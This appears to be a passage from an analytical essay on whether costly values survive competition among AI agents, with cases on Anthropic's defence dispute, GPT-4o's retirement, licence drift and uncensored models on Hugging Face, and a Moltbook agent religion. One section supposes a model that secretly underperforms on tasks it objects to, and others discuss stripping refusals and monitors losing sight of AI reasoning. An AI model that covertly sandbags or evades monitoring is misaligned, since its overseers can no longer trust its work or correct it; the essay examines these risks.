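The ranking would not show how much the safeguards reduced the model's performance. The model might have led by more without them, and a developer that is well ahead can accept a constraint that would make a weaker rival uncompetitive. A large loss in a narrow field can also have little effect on an overall score. If safeguards affected 2 percent of the tasks in a test, they could lower an average score by at most 2 points out of 100, even if they made the model useless for those tasks.

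Running the model on the same tasks with and without its safeguards would give a better estimate. The developer's commercial loss would still depend on how many customers chose a competitor. The developer could limit that loss by selling a less restricted version to customers it trusts, but an absolute refusal would lose those sales too.

### When a model objects to its work

A model's own dispositions can also constrain it, against its owner's wishes. Suppose a model has ethical doubts about some of its tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, and instead of refusing them, it quietly completes only 60 percent as many as it could.

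Such behaviour would not prove that the model cared about anything for its own sake, but it would reduce the model's output whatever its cause. If these tasks made up 2 percent of the model's work, its total output would fall by only 0.8 percent. A developer that used the model mainly for such tasks would lose far more output, and might also draw false conclusions from work it believed to be sincere.

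The obvious response, training the model until it completes the tasks, could make concealment worse. Suppose a model openly refuses half of the tasks it objects to and does quietly poor work on the other half. If the owner penalises every refusal but notices only one in ten cases of poor work, training will mostly remove the refusals. The model's objections could then survive as poor work, which harms the owner more.

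An open refusal does the owner less harm than a concealed one, because the owner can immediately give the task to a person or another model. An owner who accepts refusals and penalises only concealment gives up some work but can trust the rest. A competitor whose model does not object to the refused tasks would still have an advantage on them.

Developers can train away only the deception they notice, so hidden objections also limit Boudry's assurance that they train deception away. A model could keep its objections as long as its poor work looked like honest failure.

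### A company that refused a large customer

In 2026, the AI developer Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense by refusing to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI, a rival developer, announced its own agreement with the Defense Department that day and said it contained similar protections.

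Even if the department had paid the full $200 million in a single year, the contract would have added only 1.4 percent to Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was about $14 billion that month. The label was a much greater threat. Anthropic executives told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue, possibly by billions of dollars. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

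The dispute also attracted customers. Within a day or so, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. By early April, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion. Most of that growth probably had causes other than the refusal, since revenue was already rising quickly and depended heavily on business customers.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund suspended its exclusions when the potential cost rose, but Anthropic kept its limits despite an immediate threat. Anthropic could do this because it was growing fast and had many other customers. A firm that depended on the department for half its revenue might not have survived long enough to win in court or attract new users. The dispute also shows that a powerful customer can punish an owner for keeping a value, so the owner can lose far more than the contract.

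The limits may have been partly instrumental. They may have helped Anthropic recruit staff and win trust, and the company also argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic gave up immediate income to keep the limits, whatever its motives.

### Customers who wanted an old model back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner and protested. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying users. The company retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, despite further protests, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

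That percentage probably understates how many people liked the model, because users had to pay for it and select it in place of the default. ChatGPT has several hundred million users, so even a small percentage could be several hundred thousand people. But their attachment to the model affected OpenAI's income only if they would cancel if they lost it. If 500,000 people each paid $20 a month and a tenth of them cancelled, the company would lose $1 million a month, which it could compare with the cost of keeping an old model running.

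The protests kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. Customers could influence OpenAI, but they could not copy the model themselves because OpenAI kept its weights private.

The case also shows that customers may select for a trait that only resembles the value they think they are rewarding. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. People who want a caring companion may struggle to tell one from a model that tells them what they want to hear, and flattery may keep them subscribed longer.

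### What open models inherit

Anyone can keep running an open-weight model they like, or try to remove a trait they dislike. Hugging Face, a website where people publish such models, therefore provides a record of what new owners keep. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on the site and traced which ones people had made by further training other models.

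Each model page states a licence, which may restrict how people use the model. In about 15 percent of 320,065 parent–child pairs, the child model had a different licence from its parent. If that rate applied equally to every licence and generation, and no lineage returned to its original licence after a change, 44 percent of lineages would still have the original licence after five generations.

Most of the changes were away from licences with commercial or other restrictions. Many were to permissive licences, which allow almost any use, and some were to copyleft licences, which require people to share derived works on the same terms. Some of these changes may have violated the original licence.

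Documentation also became thinner. A derived model's description was about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30 percent of derived models had descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Careful documentation is a small example of a practice that takes time, mostly helps strangers, and often gets dropped when people copy something.

Laufer and colleagues found further evidence that the changes had a common direction. If 15 of a model's 100 features changed at random in each of its children, each child would share 85 features with the parent, but two siblings would share only about 72 with each other. In the real data, siblings were more alike than parents and children, so the siblings' makers must often have made the same changes.

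This does not show that permissively licensed models left more descendants. People may prefer permissive licences or accept whatever their software fills in. Like the prompt-writing model in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral market, they could change a population without selection among its members. These comparisons also used descriptions and labels, which may not match what a model does.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed licences from a dataset to a model trained on it, and then to an application that used the model. Among chains where every item had a recognised licence, permissive licences survived both steps 95.1 percent of the time, while each kind of licence that imposed obligations survived less than 7 percent of the time.

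The high survival rate of permissive licences is weaker evidence of inheritance than it looks, because developers usually chose permissive licences even when the original was not permissive. For example, 93.1 percent of licence changes or continuations from copyleft datasets led to permissively licensed models. A permissive licence could therefore appear to be inherited when the next developer would have chosen one anyway.

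The losses depended on the step:

| Licence | Survived from dataset to model | Survived from model to application |
|---|---|---|
| Copyleft | 0.9% | 39.0% |
| Machine-learning licences with use restrictions | 55.8% | 4.2% |

Of 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and had a recognised licence, 314 had dropped the model's machine-learning licence. Such licences may ban uses such as surveillance, but Jewitt and colleagues suggest that they are dropped because developers have no tools to enforce these bans. In comparison, developers have decades of experience with copyleft and tools that check for it.

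This is what the models of norms would predict if enforcement makes the difference, but the comparison does not prove that it does. Some developers may have chosen copyleft for their own reasons, and the licences differ in what they require. The sample covers popular models whose makers disclosed their training data, and only 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face have such disclosures. An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5 percent of transitions from model to application removed restrictive terms by switching to a permissive licence.

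Refusals are more like values inside the model than licences are, because training builds them into the weights. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed refusals. It found that others had republished each one 2.4 times on average, so copies can remain online after the original is taken down. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one method of removing refusals, compared with about 600 in 2024.

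In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), unmodified models complied with 19.2 percent of unsafe requests on average, and models modified to weaken their refusals complied with far more. People can also weaken refusals by accident. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that further training on harmless examples sometimes had this effect.

Even 6,000 models would be only about 0.3 percent of the 1.86 million that Laufer and colleagues examined. Many of the others do things like sort images and never had refusals, so this percentage does not measure how often refusals survive. But it suggests that removing refusals has not become the normal way to adapt a model.

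Refusals are nevertheless hard to preserve in every copy of an open model. If each of 1,000 owners independently has a 0.5 percent chance of removing them and publishing the result, there is more than a 99 percent chance that at least one will. An altered model would then be available, but not necessarily common. Open release could also protect a value that puts a model at a competitive disadvantage, because one devoted owner can preserve an old model that everyone else has abandoned. GPT-4o's admirers could not do this because its weights were not public.

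### Religion on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. The next day an account announced the Church of Molt, which still had 63 places open for prophets. Its religion, Crustafarianism, drew on the lobster, the emblem of the OpenClaw software that ran the agents.

*The Mores of Machines* (Dias, 2026) describes a religion among AI agents. Its teachings include that agents should share their knowledge before they shut down, that regular system checks are prayer, and that service to humans is a duty but enslavement is a sin. Dias says the agents created the religion spontaneously. If they did, it would be a striking example of agents developing rituals nobody had asked them for.

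Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for signs of human involvement in the timing of posts. The software normally woke an agent at fixed intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent whose gaps average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour scores 0.25.

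Li scored 9,838 accounts with at least five posts on how irregularly they posted. Of these, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, which Li treated as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8 percent scored above 1, which suggested that people were prompting them. The rest were unclear. The account that started Crustafarianism posted irregularly, and none of the six viral topics that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

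The first figure probably understates autonomy. An agent could wake every four hours but post only when it found something interesting. If it posted at random on a quarter of those occasions, it would score about 0.87 over a long period, and Li would class it as unclear. Such random skipping would not push the long-run score above 1, so the evidence of human involvement is stronger for the most irregular accounts.

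A security breach then took the site offline for about 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. This fits Li's method, since people actively running their agents would notice the outage first. Crustafarian content fell from 0.51 to 0.18 percent of posts after the restart. Li attributes such declines to the loss of human effort, but interest in a week-old joke might have faded anyway.

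*Mind Viruses* (2026) provides another reason to doubt that the religion spread mainly among agents. One post urged agents to carry the religion to other websites and gave a command for installing it. Fewer than ten of the posts that repeated the command came from other agents. Some of the spread may instead have come from people who found the religion's website amusing.

Agents still wrote much of the text once the idea existed, and an agent could write scripture based on a person's joke. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that sermons, testimonials and doctrinal disputes appeared within days, and concluded that they could reflect prompts, coordination among agents, or both.

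Before the shutdown, 17.2 percent of posts used language such as "my human" for an agent's owner. Li traced this apparent custom to the site's own instructions, which suggested that agents share how they had helped "your human".

Some norms did seem to guide the agents' behaviour. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they adopted the habits of particular forums and objected when other agents departed from them. They also posted more after getting many upvotes, and then drifted further from the personalities their owners had given them. An audience can therefore weaken a trait even if nobody deletes the agent or changes its instructions.

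*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found much less mutual influence. Individual agents changed little by taking part, and the community developed no lasting leaders or shared points of reference. The two findings are compatible if agents adapt their posts to the forum but keep little of its influence when they leave. A ritual that depends on the forum could then disappear as soon as an agent left.

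Agents could also write religious posts without giving up their main jobs, although writing them used some computing power. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes posting as a side activity for agents that mainly worked as assistants or programmers.

Of the 629 agents that Li initially classed as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the later part of the study, perhaps because their owners had only been experimenting. To find out whether religion affected the agents' survival, researchers would need to compare agents that preached with similar agents that did not, and ask owners why they switched their agents off.

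## Which mechanisms could work among AI agents

Some burdensome practices lasted in human groups because people are hard to change. Nobody can copy a person in minutes, restore an earlier version of them, merge them with someone else or read their intentions directly. Owners can already copy and reset AI agents, and may in time be able to merge and inspect them reliably. These abilities weaken some of the mechanisms that sustained human practices and strengthen others.

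| Mechanism | What it needs | Do AI agents meet the condition now? | What could change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly signals | Qualities that others cannot check cheaply | Largely, because inspection is unreliable | Better inspection |
| Enforced norms | Lasting identities, memory, penalties that hurt | Only where owners answer for their agents | Fresh accounts and resets, or firm identity checks |
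| Selection between groups | Groups that differ and stay different | Weakly, because many agents run on the same few models | Groups that each adopt one model |
| Tastes of owners and customers | People who do the choosing and can pay | Yes | Handing the choice to software |
| Postponed spending | Secure property and stable goals | Partly | Cheap defence, or theft and changing goals |
| Slack | Spare resources, or conditions that change before selection has done its work | In many markets | Faster copying |
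| Limits on competition | Rules that rivals cannot escape | Only locally | Agreements that all sides can verify |

### Displays and audits

Many of nature's extravagant displays, such as the peacock's tail, serve courtship, and Bostrom doubts that such displays would last among beings that reproduce by copying. Copying removes the need to impress mates, but people also display to allies, rivals and customers, and an AI agent still has to impress whoever hires or copies it.

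Audits are a more serious threat to wasteful signalling. An honest agent can pass one easily, and better audits reduce the amount of waste that signalling can support. In the exchange where a dishonest agent could steal 20 units before the others expelled it, applicants must each destroy more than 20 units to keep dishonest agents away if there is no audit. Suppose an auditor inspects applicants after they have destroyed their units, catches half of the dishonest ones and never rejects an honest one. A dishonest applicant can then expect to steal only 10 units, so having to destroy just over 10 deters it. If the auditor catches 90 percent, just over 2 is enough.

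The auditor that Bostrom imagines does not yet exist. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests AI models before their release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

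A common way to monitor an agent is to have another model read its actions and written reasoning. This works less well when the agent does more of its thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported a similar decline in monitorability between two of its models.

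The alternative is to inspect the activations, the numbers inside a network as it runs. Lindsey's team is working on this, but its tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The team has also moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. These teams study their own companies' models, so an outside auditor with less access would probably do worse.

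People may be fooled by a program even when they can read every line of it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a 2015 programming contest in which contestants wrote software for nuclear disarmament that was supposed to check whether an object was a real warhead. The winning program looked harmless but would accept an object containing very little nuclear material, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling fake weapons. Neural networks are much harder to read than such a program.

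Even when inspection is poor enough for displays to be useful, they have two weaknesses. First, an owner could gain entry with an honest agent and replace it with a dishonest one the next day. A returnable deposit handles this better than a display such as a concert, because the owner can still lose the deposit after the swap. Second, displays fail when the stakes are high. If a dishonest agent could steal 2,000 units and the auditor catches 90 percent of such agents, it would expect to gain 200, so applicants would have to destroy more than 200 to deter it. Honest agents, which expect to earn only 100 on the exchange, would stay away.

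Bostrom still questions whether the surviving displays would be worth having, and compares the nightingale's song with the toad's croak. Software agents would probably choose displays that are easy to verify, such as destroying money or running pointless calculations. Signalling could therefore preserve wasteful displays for a long time without preserving anything worth having, such as music.

### Punishing an agent that has copies

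Enforcement works only if others can recognise an offender later. Suppose an agent with a good record earns 10 units a day more than an unknown one, and a good record takes 30 days to build. An agent that cheats and loses its record gives up 300 units, so small frauds are not worth it. But if its owner can buy another account with a good record for 5 units, any fraud that brings in more than 5 is profitable.

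Copying can also make penalties harsher. If 1,000 copies share one record, a single fraud costs their owner 300,000 units. The exchange can make copies share a record by attaching it to their owner, since a person can't be copied and a long-established firm is expensive to replace. Expelling a single copy hardly matters to an owner who can start another in a minute.

Resetting also undermines punishment. In Köster and colleagues' foraging game, agents learned from penalties to avoid taboo berries. If an owner restores an agent from a backup made before a penalty, the agent loses what it learned and may offend again in the same circumstances. The fine still deters the owner, provided the exchange keeps its own records. An offender could also merge with an agent that has a clean record, so the exchange would need a rule about who inherits the debts, as company law has for mergers.

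All these repairs enforce norms through owners, so a practice can survive without any agent caring about it. In Henrich and Boyd's account, people who came to care about a norm broke it less often and so paid fewer fines. An owner can get the same reliability from a short script that sends the morning declaration automatically. Whether the agent cares matters little for a rule against fraud, which protects clients whatever the agent's motives, but a ritual whose point is that someone finds it meaningful would lose almost all its value.

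### The conditions for cooperative values

Millidge doubts that AI agents will keep meeting all the conditions under which he expects competition to produce values like ours.

One condition for cooperation is roughly equal power, though Millidge thinks cooperation can survive fairly large differences because weaker agents can form coalitions. For example, seven agents that each control 10 percent of all computing power can restrain one that controls 30 percent if they act together. He suggests making as many AI systems as possible share values that are good for people, so that such coalitions support those values.

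Copying could upset this balance. A commenter on Millidge's talk describes an agent that uses new chips to run more copies of itself, which then go after more chips. Human empires had trouble expanding because generals rebelled and officials kept the taxes. Millidge points out that an AI system could send an exact copy of itself in place of the general. Distance would still limit expansion, because signals take years to reach even the nearest star. A copy sent there would have to act alone and might develop different aims.

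Cooperation also needs gains from trade. People want many different things, so they usually have something to exchange. Millidge worries that an AI system that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers would have much less to offer each other. Merging might help. In one commenter's example, an agent that cares about staples and has 1 percent of the bargaining power joins a larger mind that cares about paperclips. The merged mind cares 99 percent about paperclips and 1 percent about staples, and both original agents may be better off than if they had fought.

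A merger could also stop a costly value from losing its share of spending. The musical trader spends a tenth of its return on music, so if the two traders merged while they had equal capital, they could agree to spend 5 percent of their joint return on it. If they stayed separate, music would get only 2.9 percent of their combined return after a century, and the share would keep falling. But the plain trader has no reason to agree unless merging saves it money or prevents a fight. Any rival that buys no music would still outgrow the merged agent. And nobody has shown how to merge two neural networks so that the result reliably carries out such an agreement.

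Reputation works only if agents remember each other and expect to deal again. AI agents need not age, so they may have no final dealing in which cheating becomes safe. But an owner can retire an agent at any time, and an agent that expects to be switched off next month has little to lose by cheating, unless it cares what happens to its owner or its successors.

Millidge also lists communication, which agents might improve by sending each other their internal states directly. This would make plans easier to coordinate. If the states were readable and impossible to fake, it would also make cheating very difficult. He thinks many human values would then disappear, because anger at cheats has no use where nobody can cheat. That world might be better to live in, even without those values.

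His last condition is limited computation, which leads people to rely on simple rules. AI agents have limits too, since their owners pay for each token. Suppose that checking whether it is safe to cheat takes 1,000 tokens, and that one deal in 500 offers a safe chance to cheat. Checking every deal is worthwhile only if that chance brings in more than the price of 500,000 tokens. Otherwise, an agent that never checks and never cheats earns more. If the price of tokens falls by 90%, so does this threshold.

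Today's agents therefore meet several of these conditions to some extent, but prices alone could remove the last one. The conditions also favour decency only towards agents that can trade or retaliate, which excludes children, animals and people who own nothing.

### Groups that run on the same models

Competition between groups can favour a costly norm only if groups differ. According to *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, culture must vary more between groups than within them. The condition *bF* > *c* is looser, because a small difference between groups (*F*) is enough when the norm's benefit (*b*) is large compared with its cost (*c*).

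Suppose half of all agents run on a model that keeps a rule and half on one that doesn't. If exchanges of 20 agents admit members at random, differences between exchanges account for only about 5 percent of the variation in rule-keeping. The rule then spreads only if its benefit is more than 20 times the loss from keeping it. If each exchange picks one model for all its members, all of the variation is between exchanges, and the benefit only has to be slightly larger than the loss.

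So shared models can help or hurt, depending on how groups use them. If the whole industry adopts a single model, either every group keeps the rule or none does, which leaves no differences between groups for competition to select among. The developer's next update can then change whether the rule is kept in every group at once.

Smith notes that among people, conformity, prestige and punishment can keep newcomers from blurring the differences between groups. An owner of AI agents can achieve the same effect by giving every newcomer the group's standard instructions. In this respect, groups of AI agents could stay distinct more easily than human groups, as long as their owners do not all install the same instructions.

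Fast imitation makes that last condition hard to meet, and visible traits are easier to imitate than hidden ones. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* compares radio antennas with a good bookkeeping system. Rival crews can see the antennas on a boat and copy them, but they cannot see the bookkeeping, which may spread only because groups without it fail. An owner who studies a successful exchange could likewise copy its fees and morning declaration but miss the honest dealing that kept its clients.

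Some differences may last because groups want to be different. *The cultural evolution of distortion in music* describes a simulation in which people weighed how good a musical trait was in itself against fitting in with their own group and standing apart from another. The two groups kept separate tastes when the trait's own merit had a weight of 0.02, but ended up with nearly the same taste when the weight was 0.06. Such differences survive where the choice between them hardly matters, so competition does little to favour either. AI agents may not need them to show which group they belong to, because a digital key can prove membership more easily.

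Selection between groups could at least be much faster than it was in New Guinea. If a fifth of the villages without a fully protective norm failed in each generation, the norm would take nearly 500 years to spread. If exchanges without it failed at the same rate every month, it would take about 20 months, and useless norms would disappear just as quickly.

A team made up entirely of one agent's copies is the extreme case, because no member differs from the rest. Millidge compares the formation of such a team to the evolution of animals from single cells. A copy that changed and started to reproduce for its own benefit would be the equivalent of cancer, so the team would need defences against its own members. Such teams might cooperate better than any human group, and they would not need friendship or fairness to do so.

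### Tastes at the speed of copying

An owner who likes an agent's values can preserve them more exactly than any human tradition could, because a saved copy of the agent does not age and the owner can check it for errors. Assadi notes that if an agent's goals shift as it learns, people may be able to reset it to an earlier state.

The weak point is the owner's attention, because someone who reviews agents once a month cannot supervise a population that copies itself every few minutes. The owner has to let software choose, and will probably have it compare profits because they are easy to measure. The taste for music then survives only if the owner remembers to put it in the instructions. Customers face the same problem when agents shop for them, since a buyer who would pay extra for fairly traded coffee has to say so in advance.

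Small changes in values also add up quickly. Suppose that in each generation 1 percent of the agents that value music lose the taste, and 0.1 percent of the others acquire it. The share that values music would settle at about 9 percent, even if valuing music doesn't put agents at a competitive disadvantage. Bostrom makes the general point that agents who lose such preferences must be balanced by others who gain them. Regularly comparing agents with a saved original would prevent much of the loss, but it would also undo anything worthwhile they had learned about music.

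At least somebody wants a value that depends on people's tastes. But people may leave others to pay for it, as Bostrom warns, unless enough of them join a common fund.

### Waiting until it is safe

An agent that postpones its spending avoids falling behind, but it needs a time when it can safely stop competing. Assadi thinks that time could come if defence became much easier than attack. The Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean are a possible precedent. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the major continents, but until ships improved they could not reach the most remote islands, where people could keep their way of life without competing. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will completely separate groups of galaxies, which would give their inhabitants the same protection.

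Fast copying makes the wait riskier. Suppose each generation has a 99.99 percent chance of passing on the wish to eventually buy music. With one generation a year, the wish is 99.5 percent likely to last fifty years. With one a week, the chance is about 77 percent. With one an hour, it is practically zero unless something repairs the copying errors. An agent could store its original goals and consult them, but it would have to keep wanting to do so.

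If the plan works, it preserves exactly what the agent set out to preserve, and on a larger scale. It doesn't work for honesty or care for the weak, because an agent cannot postpone them.

### Slack when selection is fast

Many common customs today seem to make societies less competitive. For example, Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Such customs last partly because rich societies can survive the disadvantage, and partly because technology keeps changing what is advantageous, so selection rarely has time to remove them. If technology stopped advancing, competition could eliminate them.

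Among AI agents, competition might eliminate a disadvantageous value even while technology advances, if agents are copied often enough. Suppose that agents with the value fall 1 percent behind their rivals in each round of copying, and that a new kind of model changes the market every three months. With one round a week, the group shrinks by about 12 percent relative to its rivals before the market changes. With one round an hour, it shrinks to less than a billionth of its original relative size.

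These figures exaggerate what happens today, because agents need chips to run on and most owners don't replace them every hour. Copying in minutes matters only if selection also happens in minutes. A firm that tests a thousand variants overnight and keeps the most profitable one comes close to this, while a household that keeps the same assistant for years does not. Slack is therefore likely to last longest where nobody measures agents' performance carefully. It protects bad habits just as much as it protects values people care about.

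### Changing who wins

The other mechanisms leave the competition as it is. Bostrom considers changing it, either by preventing rivals that lack a value from arising or by changing the rules so that agents with the value do at least as well as those without it.

Agents' values can change as they learn, so prevention might require banning all experimentation and personal change. Bostrom considers such a static world undesirable in itself. He would use prevention only in particular cases, such as a law against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

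Changing the rules is more flexible. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to bans, because efficient agents produce useful things even if they enjoy nothing themselves. In the case of the two traders, a small transfer is enough. If they have equal capital, a government can take 5 percent of the plain trader's return and give it to the musical one, and both will grow at 9.5 percent. The tax can be lower if musical agents hold a smaller share of capital. If they hold only 1 percent, the government needs to take just a thousandth of everyone else's return.

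The subsidy has to match the cost of music fairly closely. If it is too small, agents that value music still fall behind. If it is too large, agents that don't care about music will buy some to collect the subsidy. People would still hear the music, which may be all they want, but the subsidy would no longer protect agents that value it.

A country cannot keep this up indefinitely if its rivals grow faster by not doing it. Software can also move abroad far more easily than a factory can. Bostrom's solution is therefore a singleton, an authority with no outside rivals. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine, a stable alliance or even a moral code that enforces itself. It might interfere little in daily life, as long as it could prevent challenges to its basic rules.

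A singleton might also emerge from conflict. Bostrom suggests that if agents could prove they had permanently committed to an alliance, rival coalitions might bargain for the support of uncommitted agents when a war broke out. Some agents that cared about art and leisure might join the winning side in return for lasting protection. He considers this route wasteful and dangerous, since an agreement could produce the same result without the war.

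### Routes to an agreement

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may be a past example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. No one could choose between the two ways of life for humanity as a whole.

He sees only three routes that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or an advantage for defence so great that communities could ignore their rivals. If each has an even chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 percent, assuming that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI systems first. The chance could be higher, because a world government could exist and still choose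 not to limit competition. To bring the minimum below 1 percent, each route would need about a 78 percent chance of working if the ones before it had failed.

Coordination does not always need a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day. They watched each other and enforced the system themselves. But they knew one another and could see who was fishing where. An agreement among the owners of AI agents would have to cover activity inside data centres, which is much harder to observe.

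The parties also have to trust promises about the future. Assadi describes two countries that agree one of them would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources accordingly and avoid fighting. But the favoured country might use its larger share to grow stronger and then demand more. Each side could put money in escrow and lose it if it broke the deal. The two could also jointly build machines that enforce the deal, though the warhead contest shows why they might not trust the machines.

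Assadi argues that AI systems like today's might find their own networks as hard to read as we find our brains. If so, they may not be able to solve this by showing each other their code, as many people expect advanced systems to do. Better inspection would make costly signals unnecessary, but it would also make treaties, fines and subsidies much easier to enforce. If AI systems keep getting harder to monitor, agreements among them will be harder to reach just as competition speeds up.

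### How much control this takes

A world government strong enough to limit competition could also become a tyranny that nobody could escape. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state might be unusually stable. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with, and its economy could stagnate without falling behind a rival. Assadi thinks promoting coordination among many parties may be more promising.

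Carlsmith has similar fears about limiting which agents may exist. An authority might have to restrict reproduction, growth, military power, technical progress and settlement in space. It would also have to foresee threats from within and keep its own aims from changing. He compares this to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. People who call for such control tend to picture their preferred version, but may get incompetence, stagnation or a monopoly that shuts out newcomers. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this control, at least over power-maximisers.

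Enforcing even that narrow limit would be difficult. A power-maximiser reinvests everything it earns, and so does an agent saving for a concert in fifty years. Until the concert, an inspector could tell them apart only by reading their goals. If the inspector cannot do that reliably, a cautious authority will ban both.
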